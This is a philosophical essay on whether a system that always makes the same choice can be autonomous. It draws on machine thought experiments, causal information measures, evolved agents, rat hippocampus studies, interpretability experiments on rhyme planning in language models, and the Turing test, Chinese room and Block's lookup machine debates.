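A white-box observer can open the Blocked chooser and find its backup. She can also change one part at a time and rerun the machine to learn what that part does. This lets her distinguish the Blocked chooser from the Fixed machine, even though the two gave the same results in every test of inputs and menus.

In the Firm chooser, the observer lowers x's score from 10 to 5. Because y scores 6 and 7 on inputs 3 and 4, the machine now emits y on those inputs. The Blocked chooser already scores x at 5, so she leaves its scores unchanged and removes the backup, after which it also emits y on inputs 3 and 4. She finds no scores in the other two machines, since the Fixed machine has only a part that produces x and the Table machine has only a list.

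| Machine | Inputs 0 to 2 | Inputs 3 and 4 | x unavailable | x's score set to 5 | Backup removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | x | x | nothing | no score to set | no backup |
| Table machine | x | y | nothing on 0 to 2, y on 3 and 4 | no score to set | no backup |
| Flexible chooser | x | y | y | no change | no backup |
| Firm chooser | x | x | y | y on 3 and 4 | no backup |
| Blocked chooser | x | x | nothing | no change | y on 3 and 4 |

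No two rows are now the same. The observer can also find out whether a system that always takes x has considered y, which no set of choices could show. The Firm chooser computes a number for y that rises from 3 to 7 with the input, even though it never selects y. The device that follows the rule "emit x if x is on the menu, otherwise emit y" computes nothing for y while x is available.

In a real system, no part is labelled "score", so the observer has to work out what each part is from what it does. If she lowers the Flexible chooser's score for x from 5 to 3, the output changes to y on both input 1 and input 2, because both inputs go through the same comparison. She can also change the Table machine's output by editing its list, but each edit affects only one input.

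Lowering the Firm chooser's score for x changes only how strongly the machine favours x. The score for y, the comparison and the route to the window were already there. A critic could still object that the change builds a different machine, just as replacing the Fixed machine's stamp with one that prints y wouldn't show that y had been an option all along. But the new stamp is the only part of the Fixed machine that can produce a y. The objection works better for the Blocked chooser. Removing the backup shows that y was winning the comparison on inputs 3 and 4, but the machine as built had no way to emit it.

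### Watching the parts and setting them

An observer who only watches the inside of a machine can still miss what its parts would do in states the machine does not enter. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares measures of autonomy that differ in which states they use. Information-theoretic measures, such as the one Bertschinger and colleagues proposed, usually rely on the states a system happened to pass through. Causal measures rely on what happens when an experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states, including states it might never enter by itself.

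*Effective information* is a causal measure of how far a system's present state determines its next one:

EI = (1/N) Σ D(p(next | v) ‖ p(next))

The sum runs over all N states v. The experimenter sets the system to each v and finds the probability of each next state, p(next | v). Averaging these probabilities over all v gives p(next). D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. Effective information is therefore the mutual information between successive states when the experimenter picks the earlier state uniformly at random.

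We can do the same calculation for a single link inside the choosers, from the letter that wins the comparison to the letter the machine outputs. In the Firm chooser, x always wins while both letters are available, so an observer who only watches finds 0 bits. If she sets the winner by hand, to x half the time and y half the time, the output follows her setting. Each setting makes one letter certain, and that letter's average probability across the two settings is one half, so D is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 for both settings and the effective information is 1 bit. The Blocked chooser outputs x whichever letter she sets, so its effective information is 0 bits.

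Empowerment led to the same conclusions as effective information, and differs from it only in using whichever frequencies carry the most information. With a backup that lets half of the y's through, effective information is about 0.31 bits and empowerment is about 0.32 bits.

A result of 1 bit describes only one link in the machine. Suppose the Firm chooser's comparison had broken and always reported x, whatever the scores were. An observer who set the winner by hand would bypass the fault and still measure 1 bit, even though y could no longer win. The observer would discover the fault only by setting the scores as well.

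### Evolved agents that perform equally well

Albantakis tested whether such measures depend on what a system does or on how it does it. She used *Markov Brains*, small networks of on/off units whose connections and rules evolve through mutation and selection. Each network had up to four hidden units between its sensors and motors. The networks controlled simulated agents that had to follow a winding path with signs indicating left and right turns.

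The task had three versions, each with 50 separate runs of evolution. In the simplest, the same sign always meant left. In another, the two signs swapped meanings at random between trials, so an agent had to learn and remember what each one meant. The hardest version had four signs with changing meanings. Albantakis took one agent from the last generation of each run and kept those that completed every path: 50 from the simplest version, 31 from the version with two changing signs and 16 from the hardest. These 97 agents also succeeded on two new paths. On average, they had 1.9 connected hidden units in the simplest version and 3.4 in each of the others.

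She compared four families of measures. Structural measures describe the wiring, such as the largest group of units that can all influence one another. The information-theoretic family includes the observational measures described above, and the causal family includes the intervention-based ones. Dynamical measures describe how complex the activity is and how long it takes to settle.

| Measure | Result among the successful agents |
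|---|---|
| Bertschinger's measure, from recorded activity | About 0 bits with fixed signs and 1 bit with changing signs; agents on the same task barely differ |
| The same measure, from interventions | Higher with changing signs; agents on the same task differ considerably |
| Hidden units' share in causing movements | Agents on the same task differ considerably |
| Integrated information | Zero for every agent without a loop between different hidden units |

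The observed measure therefore identified the task but revealed little about the agent. Albantakis thinks its 1 bit is probably the memory of which sign means left. The bit might vanish, she thinks, if the calculation included more of the agent's past inputs, since the agent learned the meaning from its surroundings. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate situation. The observed and intervention-based versions of the measure had a correlation of 0.70, so agents that scored higher on one often scored higher on the other, but only interventions revealed large differences between agents that had evolved for the same task.

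The measured complexity of an agent's activity also depended on the method. When Albantakis put the agents in every possible state with their inputs held constant, instead of using recordings from the task, the ranking of the three tasks reversed. The agents that had evolved with two changing signs then had the most complex activity. Evidently they could do more internally than the task had brought out, as the Firm chooser can.

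The hidden units' share in causing movements didn't correlate with the other measures of autonomy. One agent from the simplest task had no integrated information and a low score on the causal version of Bertschinger's measure, but its hidden units contributed a great deal to its movements. These results don't provide a single ranking of the agents by autonomy.

Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. Her agents don't quite demonstrate this, because they were equally successful but didn't behave identically. In the version with four signs, two of the 16 successful agents had no working connection to any sign sensor and completed the paths in some other way, so some of the internal differences may reflect different strategies. The Fixed machine and the Firm chooser are a better example, because their outputs match on every input. We still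 need an account of autonomy before we can say that their internal difference is a difference in autonomy.

### Integrated information

*Integrated information* (Φ), a measure from a theory of consciousness, is how much the parts of a system constrain one another in ways that would be lost if the system were divided. The measure requires every part to have both causes and effects within the system. In a *feed-forward* network, signals never return to a unit they have left, so the first units have no causes inside the network and the last have no effects inside it. Φ is therefore zero for any such network, however well it performs.

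This makes Φ useless for our five machines. The choosers send signals in one direction, from the input to the scores, then to the comparison and the window, so the Firm chooser's Φ is zero, the same as the Fixed machine's. We could raise the Fixed machine's Φ by adding two parts that do nothing except copy each other's state. They would form an integrated pair, but the machine would still stamp x, and the pair would have no effect on the stamping.

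Critics have mostly attacked Φ as a measure of consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that simple networks of logic gates that do nothing intelligent could have a higher Φ than a human brain. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that a network with loops can be "unfolded" into a feed-forward network that behaves the same way but has a Φ of zero. They concluded that no experiment could support a theory that ties consciousness to Φ.

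Aaronson's criticism applies equally well to autonomy, since a system can have a high Φ without evaluating anything. The unfolding argument is less damaging here, because anyone who thinks autonomy depends on where behavior comes from already accepts that two systems can behave alike and differ in autonomy. Such a person still needs a reason to care about loops in particular. Albantakis's reason is that an autonomous system should form a unified whole, distinct from its surroundings. This is a reasonable requirement for an organism, but meeting it doesn't show whether an organism that always does the same thing has chosen to.

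### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues also look at the mechanism. They give an equation for each of their three classes of system, writing I for the input, R for the output and ε for random error:

- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)
- Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t))

A Class I system only scales its input by a factor α that doesn't depend on it, so someone who knew α could recover the input from the output, apart from the error. A Class II system applies a fixed rule T, which can reshape the input so that nobody could recover it. Class III, the only class that can include agents, adds a rule G that updates T after each output.

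The boundary between Class I and Class II is unclear. Kagan and colleagues place classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" for any control that switches something fully on or off. They also say that a Class I thermostat acts when the temperature reaches a threshold, yet they list thresholding among the things a Class II rule can do. A threshold loses information, since the exact temperature can't be worked out from the fact that the heating is on. An ordinary thermostat therefore doesn't belong in Class I according to the equations.

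Memory might explain the difference. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to store, at 20 degrees, which limit the temperature reached last. But many ordinary on/off thermostats do this too. The thermostat that Kagan and colleagues simulate doesn't help explain the difference, because it switches between two settings on a timer, regardless of its input.

Our machines also fall between Class I and Class II. None has any memory, which suggests Class I, but all of them turn five inputs into at most two letters, which suggests Class II. This doesn't affect the verdict on agency, because none of them is in Class III, which requires a machine to change its own rule.

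A system can easily meet the criteria for Class III. The machine that adds 1 to x's score whenever it emits x fits the equations exactly, although a random draw determined its preference for x. This is consistent with the claim that membership in the class is necessary but not sufficient for agency. The harder problem is that a system could leave the class when it stops adjusting its scores. Suppose a machine adjusts its scores for years, learns that x always gives the best results, and then stops adjusting them. By these definitions, it could have been an agent while it was learning but can't be one now, even though it emits x because of what it learned.

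Kagan and colleagues demonstrate tests that use only a system's input and output. An observer plots output against input and looks for loops, which indicate memory, then checks whether the slope drifts over time, which indicates adaptation. A system with constant output produces a flat line with no loop or drift, whatever changes inside it. To classify such a system, the observer would have to measure its internal parts.

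### The path a rat doesn't take

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mostly when an animal is in a particular location. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can estimate which location their activity represents, which isn't always where the animal is. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a choice point in a maze, the represented location sometimes moved ahead of them, down one path and then the other.

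In 2020, Kenneth Kay and colleagues found a more regular pattern in moving rats. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a later review by members of the same team, describes representations of alternative locations that switch as fast as the theta rhythm, about eight times a second, and could keep switching for many cycles in a row. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, report that the prefrontal cortex also represents future routes, with different routes in alternating theta cycles.

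A rat's brain can represent the right-hand path shortly before the rat goes left. If a rat went left every day, its behavior would look the same whether or not this happened, but an observer could use brain recordings to tell whether its brain represented both paths or only the left. This is the closest biology has come to looking inside a Firm chooser and finding a number for y.

Finding that a brain represents a path doesn't show that it compares that path with another, and a rat could represent a path even if someone had blocked it. *Thinking about possibilities* mentions that the alternatives can also be places in front of and behind the animal, which suggests that some of this activity surveys the surroundings instead of weighing a decision. The researchers in these studies recorded the activity but didn't suppress the representation of one path to see whether the rat would take the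 other.

Brain activity can also show what a rat is about to do. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a decoding program predicted whether rats would go left or right well above chance while they were still on the stem shared by both routes. This is evidence about the option the rats took, and if a rat always went left, an observer could easily make the same prediction without any recordings.

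### The rhymes a language model doesn't use

Researchers can intervene much more precisely on a language model, a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

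Researchers found that when a language model was writing a rhyming couplet, *features* for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have matched to a concept. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

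Suppressing "rabbit" is like taking x off the menu, except that the menu is inside the model. The appearance of "habit" by itself would show only what the model does after a disturbance. But the "habit" feature had been active earlier, and the two findings together are good evidence that the model had a second candidate it would normally have passed over. The "green" result shows instead that the model could build a line around a word that wasn't a candidate until the researchers added it.

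Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn against relying on decoding without interventions. They point out that if a model always output the same token, a program could predict its future tokens from its internal activity, even though the model would need no plan. Successful decoding is therefore the weakest evidence of planning in a system that always selects the same option. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

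Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because the next word should be "accountant". The largest model usually got this right. The two smallest always chose "a", so they were constant systems on this task. In the cases each model got wrong, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activity of features for words like "accountant" by five, which made "an" much more likely. The gains were slightly larger in larger models, and the smallest models seldom had any such features active. An observer who saw only the article "a" would have missed both the effect of these features and how seldom they were active in the smallest models.

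Planning a whole line was harder for these models. Changing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line changed the final rhyme in the larger models, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. *What's the plan?* (2026) gives an example from another model, Gemma2 9B, in which steering towards words like "light" is likely to change the words leading up to the rhyme as well.

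Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the line-break experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyme word's feature changed the rhyme at only one position for each combination of model and tools, usually the last token before the rhyme. Adding it at the line break nearly always made the word appear first in the new line, without changing the rhyme.

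A plan could have existed in features that Jacopin's tools didn't detect, so he copied the model's entire internal state at the line break from a matching poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. This is strong evidence that these small models don't store the rhyme at the line break, but Jacopin doesn't think it refutes the result for Claude, a much larger model. He also notes that Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan or their tools missed some of its plans, so even a white-box observer may be unable to say that a candidate was absent.

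### Counting the options inside

Many programs can set a language model to always output the token with the highest score. Given the same prompt, the model should then write the same couplet every time, so it is a constant system. But before each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. The usual way to turn these scores into probabilities is the formula that Freedman and colleagues' robot applied to a person's options, with scores in place of rewards. This formula never produces a zero, so even tokens that would make the line nonsense have some probability. In one of Jacopin's tests, his intervention raised the probability of the word he wanted from about 5 in 100 million to 0.48.

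It is unclear whether that word was an option before he intervened. It had a score and a working route to the output, like y in the Firm chooser. If that is enough to make a word an option, the model had 100,000 options when it wrote "rabbit", and its empowerment over a single token was about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). Knowles's account gives the same count if we leave all the scores blank. That count seems far too high if an option is something the system might have done for a reason.

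We could count only the tokens that the program could output. That is the whole vocabulary if the program samples tokens according to their probabilities, but only one token if it always picks the most probable. Yet everything inside the model before this last step can be identical in both cases, and someone can switch between them with a single setting.

A more natural answer is that the options were "rabbit" and "habit", because the model represented them before it wrote the line. But this count depends on how active a feature must be for researchers to include it, and on which features their tools can find. The count also applies to whole lines rather than single tokens. At the line break the model had two candidate endings, but the next token was the first word of the line, which had other candidates.

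Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, offer a formal test for action that doesn't count scores. Something a system does is an action only if, in another possible history, a system in exactly the same environment at that moment did something different next. The two systems may differ inside. With its score fixed at 10, the Firm chooser performs no action on input 2, because every possible history with that input leads to x. If we include histories in which the builder set the score at 4, some lead to y, so each x counts as an action.

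The observer therefore has to decide which histories are possible before she can apply the test, and she can't settle this by examining the inside of the machine. List and Knowles disagreed about the same choice when they disagreed about whether to hold the scores fixed. We could overlook the difficulty in the Firm chooser because its builder had given it only two letters. If he added scores for the other 24 letters and set them all at minus a million, the machine would work as before, but we would have to decide whether it now had 26 options or still had two.

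## Whether behaviour is enough: the strong and weak claims about intelligence

Perhaps any system that behaves in every respect as a chooser would is a chooser, in which case an observer would not need to examine its internals. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over a similar claim about intelligence since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by how well they converse. Much of that argument applies to autonomy too, but one important part does not.

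### Four uses of "weak" and "strong"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) distinguishes two claims about artificial intelligence. *Weak AI* is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more precisely. *Strong AI* is the claim that a computer with the right program has a mind and literally understands things. Searle accepts the weak claim and attacks the strong one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the weak view, a computer only simulates thought and its understanding is "as-if".

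Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses the terms a little differently from Searle. It defines weak AI as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the claim that such machines would actually be thinking. Searle's weak claim is instead about what computers can do for psychology. A psychologist might use computer models of memory every day and still doubt that any machine will ever act intelligently.

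Other writers use "weak AI" and "strong AI" to describe the range of a system's abilities. List calls chess computers and route planners weak AI because they do only one kind of task, and calls chatbots that can discuss many subjects strong AI. In Searle's view, a program could discuss every subject without understanding any of them, so his argument does not depend on range.

In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) defines weak autonomy as choosing the means to goals that someone else has set, and strong autonomy as setting one's own goals and values. Yamada asks only whether a system's behaviour allows meaningful interaction with others, not whether it thinks. A system could therefore have strong autonomy in this sense even if Searle were right that it had no mind.

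| Subject | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's claims | Programs are tools for studying the mind | The right program is a mind |
| The textbook's claims | Machines could act as if they were intelligent | Such machines would really think |
| Range of ability | Narrow | General |
| Autonomy | Chooses means to given goals | Sets its own goals |

In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler treats the last contrast as a matter of degree. Systems to which people hand over control of some task, such as self-driving cars, are at the mild end. At the other end, a fully autonomous agent plans its own life and revises the plan in light of experience. For the range in between, Wheeler borrows three questions from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far the system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather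 than being imposed by a designer, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. None of these questions concerns whether the system's behaviour varies, so a constant system could in principle score highly on all three, although the Firm chooser would score nothing on any of them.

The dispute over the textbook's pair of claims is about whether a machine that acts as if it were intelligent must therefore think.

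### Turing's case for conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing describes a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), McDermott sets a one-hour time limit and counts the machine as passing if the judge can do no better than chance.

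Typing hides the machine's appearance and voice, which shouldn't affect a judgement about whether it thinks. The judge can also raise any subject, from poetry to arithmetic, so skill at one task isn't enough. Turing's most persuasive argument is that we already judge one another in much the same way. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly, but we politely assume that other people think. If a machine's conversation were as good as a person's, we would need a reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

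McDermott stresses that Turing meant his test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, since a program might act intelligently without being able to talk. He also quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said asking whether machines could pass it was not the same as asking whether they think, but was "near enough for our present purposes".

A behavioural test of autonomy could work in the same way. Flexible, sensible behaviour might be enough to pass, but failing would not show that a system lacked autonomy. The test would therefore not settle whether a system that always emits x is autonomous.

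### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this conclude that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. The program could reach the same answer using stored information about restaurants.

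Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he can't read. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

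The *systems reply* is that the man is one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the batches of symbols, and that this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

This answer assumes that a part of the man can't understand something that he doesn't. That inference isn't safe in general, since a bakery isn't edible but the bread inside it is. Searle also argues that the supposed Chinese-speaking part of the man doesn't know that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, because it has only rules about which shapes follow which. Defenders of the systems reply would deny this. Searle objects that their only grounds are that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

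Even if Searle is right, his argument can't help us tell the Flexible chooser from the Table machine. He says it applies to any formal rules, and he could carry out the Flexible chooser's additions and comparisons without knowing that the numbers were scores. If autonomy requires understanding, then by his argument neither machine is autonomous.

Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. If we then found a man inside it shuffling symbols that meant nothing to him, we would stop attributing a mind to the robot. Some critics object that we know about other people's minds only from their behaviour. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. Similarly, a record of outputs could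 be our only evidence about a system's autonomy even if its autonomy consists in something else.

### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), criticises behavioural tests without claiming that programs can't think. He first improves Turing's proposal, because human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist, mainly by looking for words such as "father" and responding with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Other judges might reject an intelligent machine just because its style was machine-like. Block therefore removes the judge and supposes that we can define a sensible reply. His improved proposal defines intelligence in conversation as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

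He then describes a machine that has this capacity:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite.
2. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and emits the second line.
3. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and emits the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

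Block suggests that the programmers might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine could then chat as sensibly as she does, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his moves are brilliant but are no evidence of his own ability.

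Block calls his conclusion *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every circumstance, actual or possible, even though only one of them was intelligent. Intelligent beings needn't think as humans do. Martians with very different minds could be intelligent too, as long as they didn't work like the lookup machine.

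*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. McDermott questions whether the machine is unintelligent at all. He supposes that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert the program into a table, without anyone having to invent the replies. He argues that we should attribute to the table whatever mental states we would attribute to the program, because the table is only an optimised version of it.

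We can make the Table machine this way, by running the Flexible chooser once on each input from 0 to 4 and writing down the results. McDermott's argument would suggest that the two are equally good candidates for autonomy. But if we optimised the Firm chooser for the same five inputs, with both letters always available, an optimiser could delete the scores, the comparison and the route to y, because y never wins. That would leave a Fixed machine. If optimising a system never changed whether it was autonomous, the Fixed machine would be as autonomous as the Firm chooser. Anyone who thinks that one of our sealed boxes chooses and the other doesn't must therefore accept that optimising a system can change whether it is autonomous, even if McDermott is right about other mental states.

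### The intentional stance

Dennett offers a way to attribute beliefs and goals to a system without settling what is inside it. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, from how its designers meant it to work, or by treating it as having beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. List quotes him as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is by definition an intentional system.

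Dennett has a good argument for this view, though it may sound too generous. In *True Believers* (1981) he imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour entirely from physics. They watch a stockbroker order shares and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the Martians would miss the real pattern these all share. We see it at once because we know what he wants to buy.

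Dennett also denies that people have an extra ingredient that machines lack. He describes a person as made of about a hundred trillion cells, each "a mindless mechanism". If mindless parts ruled out beliefs and goals, people would have none either.

Block's lookup machine is a difficult case for this view. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha could predict the machine's replies from her beliefs and interests, so the machine seems to be an intentional system by Dennett's definition. Constant systems have the opposite problem. We can predict a thousand x's by saying that the system wants x, but that is hardly a voluminous prediction.

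List accepts Dennett's method but not his definition, which List thinks makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. List treats a good explanation as evidence of a capacity, not as the capacity itself. He compares this to physics, where the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

Under this revision, the evidence can be misleading. Explaining the lookup machine's replies by Aunt Bertha's beliefs may work very well, but List could say that it works because the programmers had her in mind, so it is evidence of their intelligence rather than the machine's. An observer could also miss a real agent whose record is too dull to need an explanation in terms of goals. Under Dennett's definition, the observer would not be mistaken in either case.

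List and Searle both treat behaviour as evidence, but they disagree about what can outweigh it. Searle would stop attributing a mind to the robot once he knew that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. List thinks we can correctly describe a system both by its algorithm and by its goals, just as we can describe a person as a set of firing neurons or as a voter. If he is right, discovering how the Firm chooser works would not by itself show that it had no goals.

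List also points out that good explanations are often contrastive, because people want to know why a system did one thing instead of another. We can ask this even about a system that has never done the other thing. The Firm chooser and the Fixed machine produce the same record for very different reasons. The Firm chooser emits x instead of y because x scores higher, while the Fixed machine does so because it has no part that could produce y.

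### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, move further from the idea that agency is simply a fact about a system. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system's properties don't determine. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

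Their example of a boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on how the person uses it. To identify the source of an action, an observer must choose which causal variables to consider, as we saw when the Firm chooser's builder adjusted its score every morning.

We need a principle that tells us which goals count, especially for constant systems. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. We could say that this is its goal, and even that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Without such a principle, we can't dismiss these goals as meaningless.

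Whether a system is adaptive also depends on the definition. A system that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its rule has to change, because it always responds to the same input in the same way. The Flexible chooser is therefore adaptive only by the looser standard.

Even whether a system is constant can depend on where we draw its boundary. If we include the whole Blocked chooser, the system always emits x. If we leave out the backup, the system emits y on inputs 3 and 4, and the backup then changes it to x.

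Kagan and colleagues, who look for agency in how a system processes information, object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything.

The objection is hasty, because a fact can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A seated passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. But physicists have exact rules for converting one description of motion into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, while admitting that it is unclear how to choose a good one. Until they explain how to choose, an observer can call a rock an agent by picking a suitable frame.

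Kagan and colleagues can't avoid some such choices either. They have to draw a boundary between a system and its surroundings before they can measure what the system does with its input, and they acknowledge that this boundary is often fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another. Moving the boundary doesn't change what any part does. The Blocked chooser's backup, for example, turns y into x whether or not we count it as part of the system.

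### The size of the table

Comparing the Table machine with the Flexible chooser raises a problem that closely resembles the dispute about intelligence. Both emit the same letter on every input, but only the Flexible chooser compares the options. Removing a letter from the menu makes their outputs differ, but giving the Table machine a longer list restores the match. Fifteen entries are enough to cover the five inputs with both letters available, with x missing and with y missing. If autonomy depends on evaluating options, the Table machine with the longer list matches the Flexible chooser's behaviour without being autonomous, just as Block argues that his machine would match Aunt Bertha's answers without being intelligent.

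The resemblance does not extend to how large a table has to be. Block considers the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English. If 10¹⁵ of these make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Defenders of behavioural tests, including Dennett, rely on this explosion. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a table for a long enough conversation could not physically exist, so a machine that passes must produce its replies more compactly. McDermott reports a related argument by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say Turing's claim that machines that pass the test think was only about the actual world, where nobody can build Block's machine.

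Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also argues that anyone who requires an intelligent system to avoid an explosive search has put a condition on its internal processing, and so has accepted psychologism. These are good replies to someone who defines intelligence as good conversation, but they are less effective against someone who treats good conversation as evidence of intelligence, because a machine that can't exist gives us no practical reason to distrust real ones.

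We can do the same calculation for systems that receive a whole number from 0 to 4. If the next output can depend on all n inputs so far, a complete table needs an entry for each of the 5ⁿ possible sequences. A system that always emits x needs only one entry, however many inputs it receives.

| Inputs so far | Entries if the output can depend on all of them | Entries if the output is always x |
|---|---|---|
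| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1 |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 40 | about 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 1 |

Each entry is a single letter, x or y, so it takes one bit. The table for 20 inputs would need about 12 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The table for 40 inputs would need about 95 trillion of those drives. So the argument from size depends on long sequences and on outputs that follow no simple rule. The Flexible chooser responds only to its latest input, so when both letters are available, five entries are enough to reproduce its outputs for a sequence of any length.

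The argument does not extend to a constant system. Long conversations are good evidence of intelligence because the trivial way to produce them would require an impossibly large table, but a stamp with an x on it can produce a long run of x's. Someone can therefore consistently accept that an hour of sensible conversation proves intelligence and deny that a thousand x's prove anything about autonomy. The sceptic about autonomy also has an easier task than Block, because the Fixed machine is easy to build as well as logically possible.

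### Behaviour under changed conditions

A behaviourist can reply that a thousand x's are only a small sample of the system's behaviour, which also includes what it would do under other conditions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle similarly held that calling a glass brittle means that it breaks easily, not that some hidden state causes the breaking. The Firm chooser would emit y if x were missing or if the input were 8, whereas the Fixed machine would never emit y. Although their records match, this difference in dispositions lets a behaviourist say that only the Firm chooser has another option, without mentioning what is inside either machine.

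This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that behaviour means only what has actually happened. It does not bring back the argument from size, because the Firm chooser's dispositions are almost as simple as its record. Two rules cover all of them:

- If only one letter is available, emit it.
- If both letters are available, emit y when the input is above 7 and x otherwise.

A device that followed these rules would match the Firm chooser on every menu and every whole-number input without scoring anything. Block had such cases in mind when he defined psychologism, since his definition allows two systems to match in both actual and potential behaviour.

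The behaviourist could answer that the device and the Firm chooser don't really differ. Checking whether the input is above 7 gives the same result as checking whether 3 plus the input is above 10, so the device may be doing the same comparison with the addition worked out beforehand. That seems reasonable for machines this simple. But this answer defends the device by describing how it works, and a purely behavioural account was supposed to make such descriptions unnecessary.

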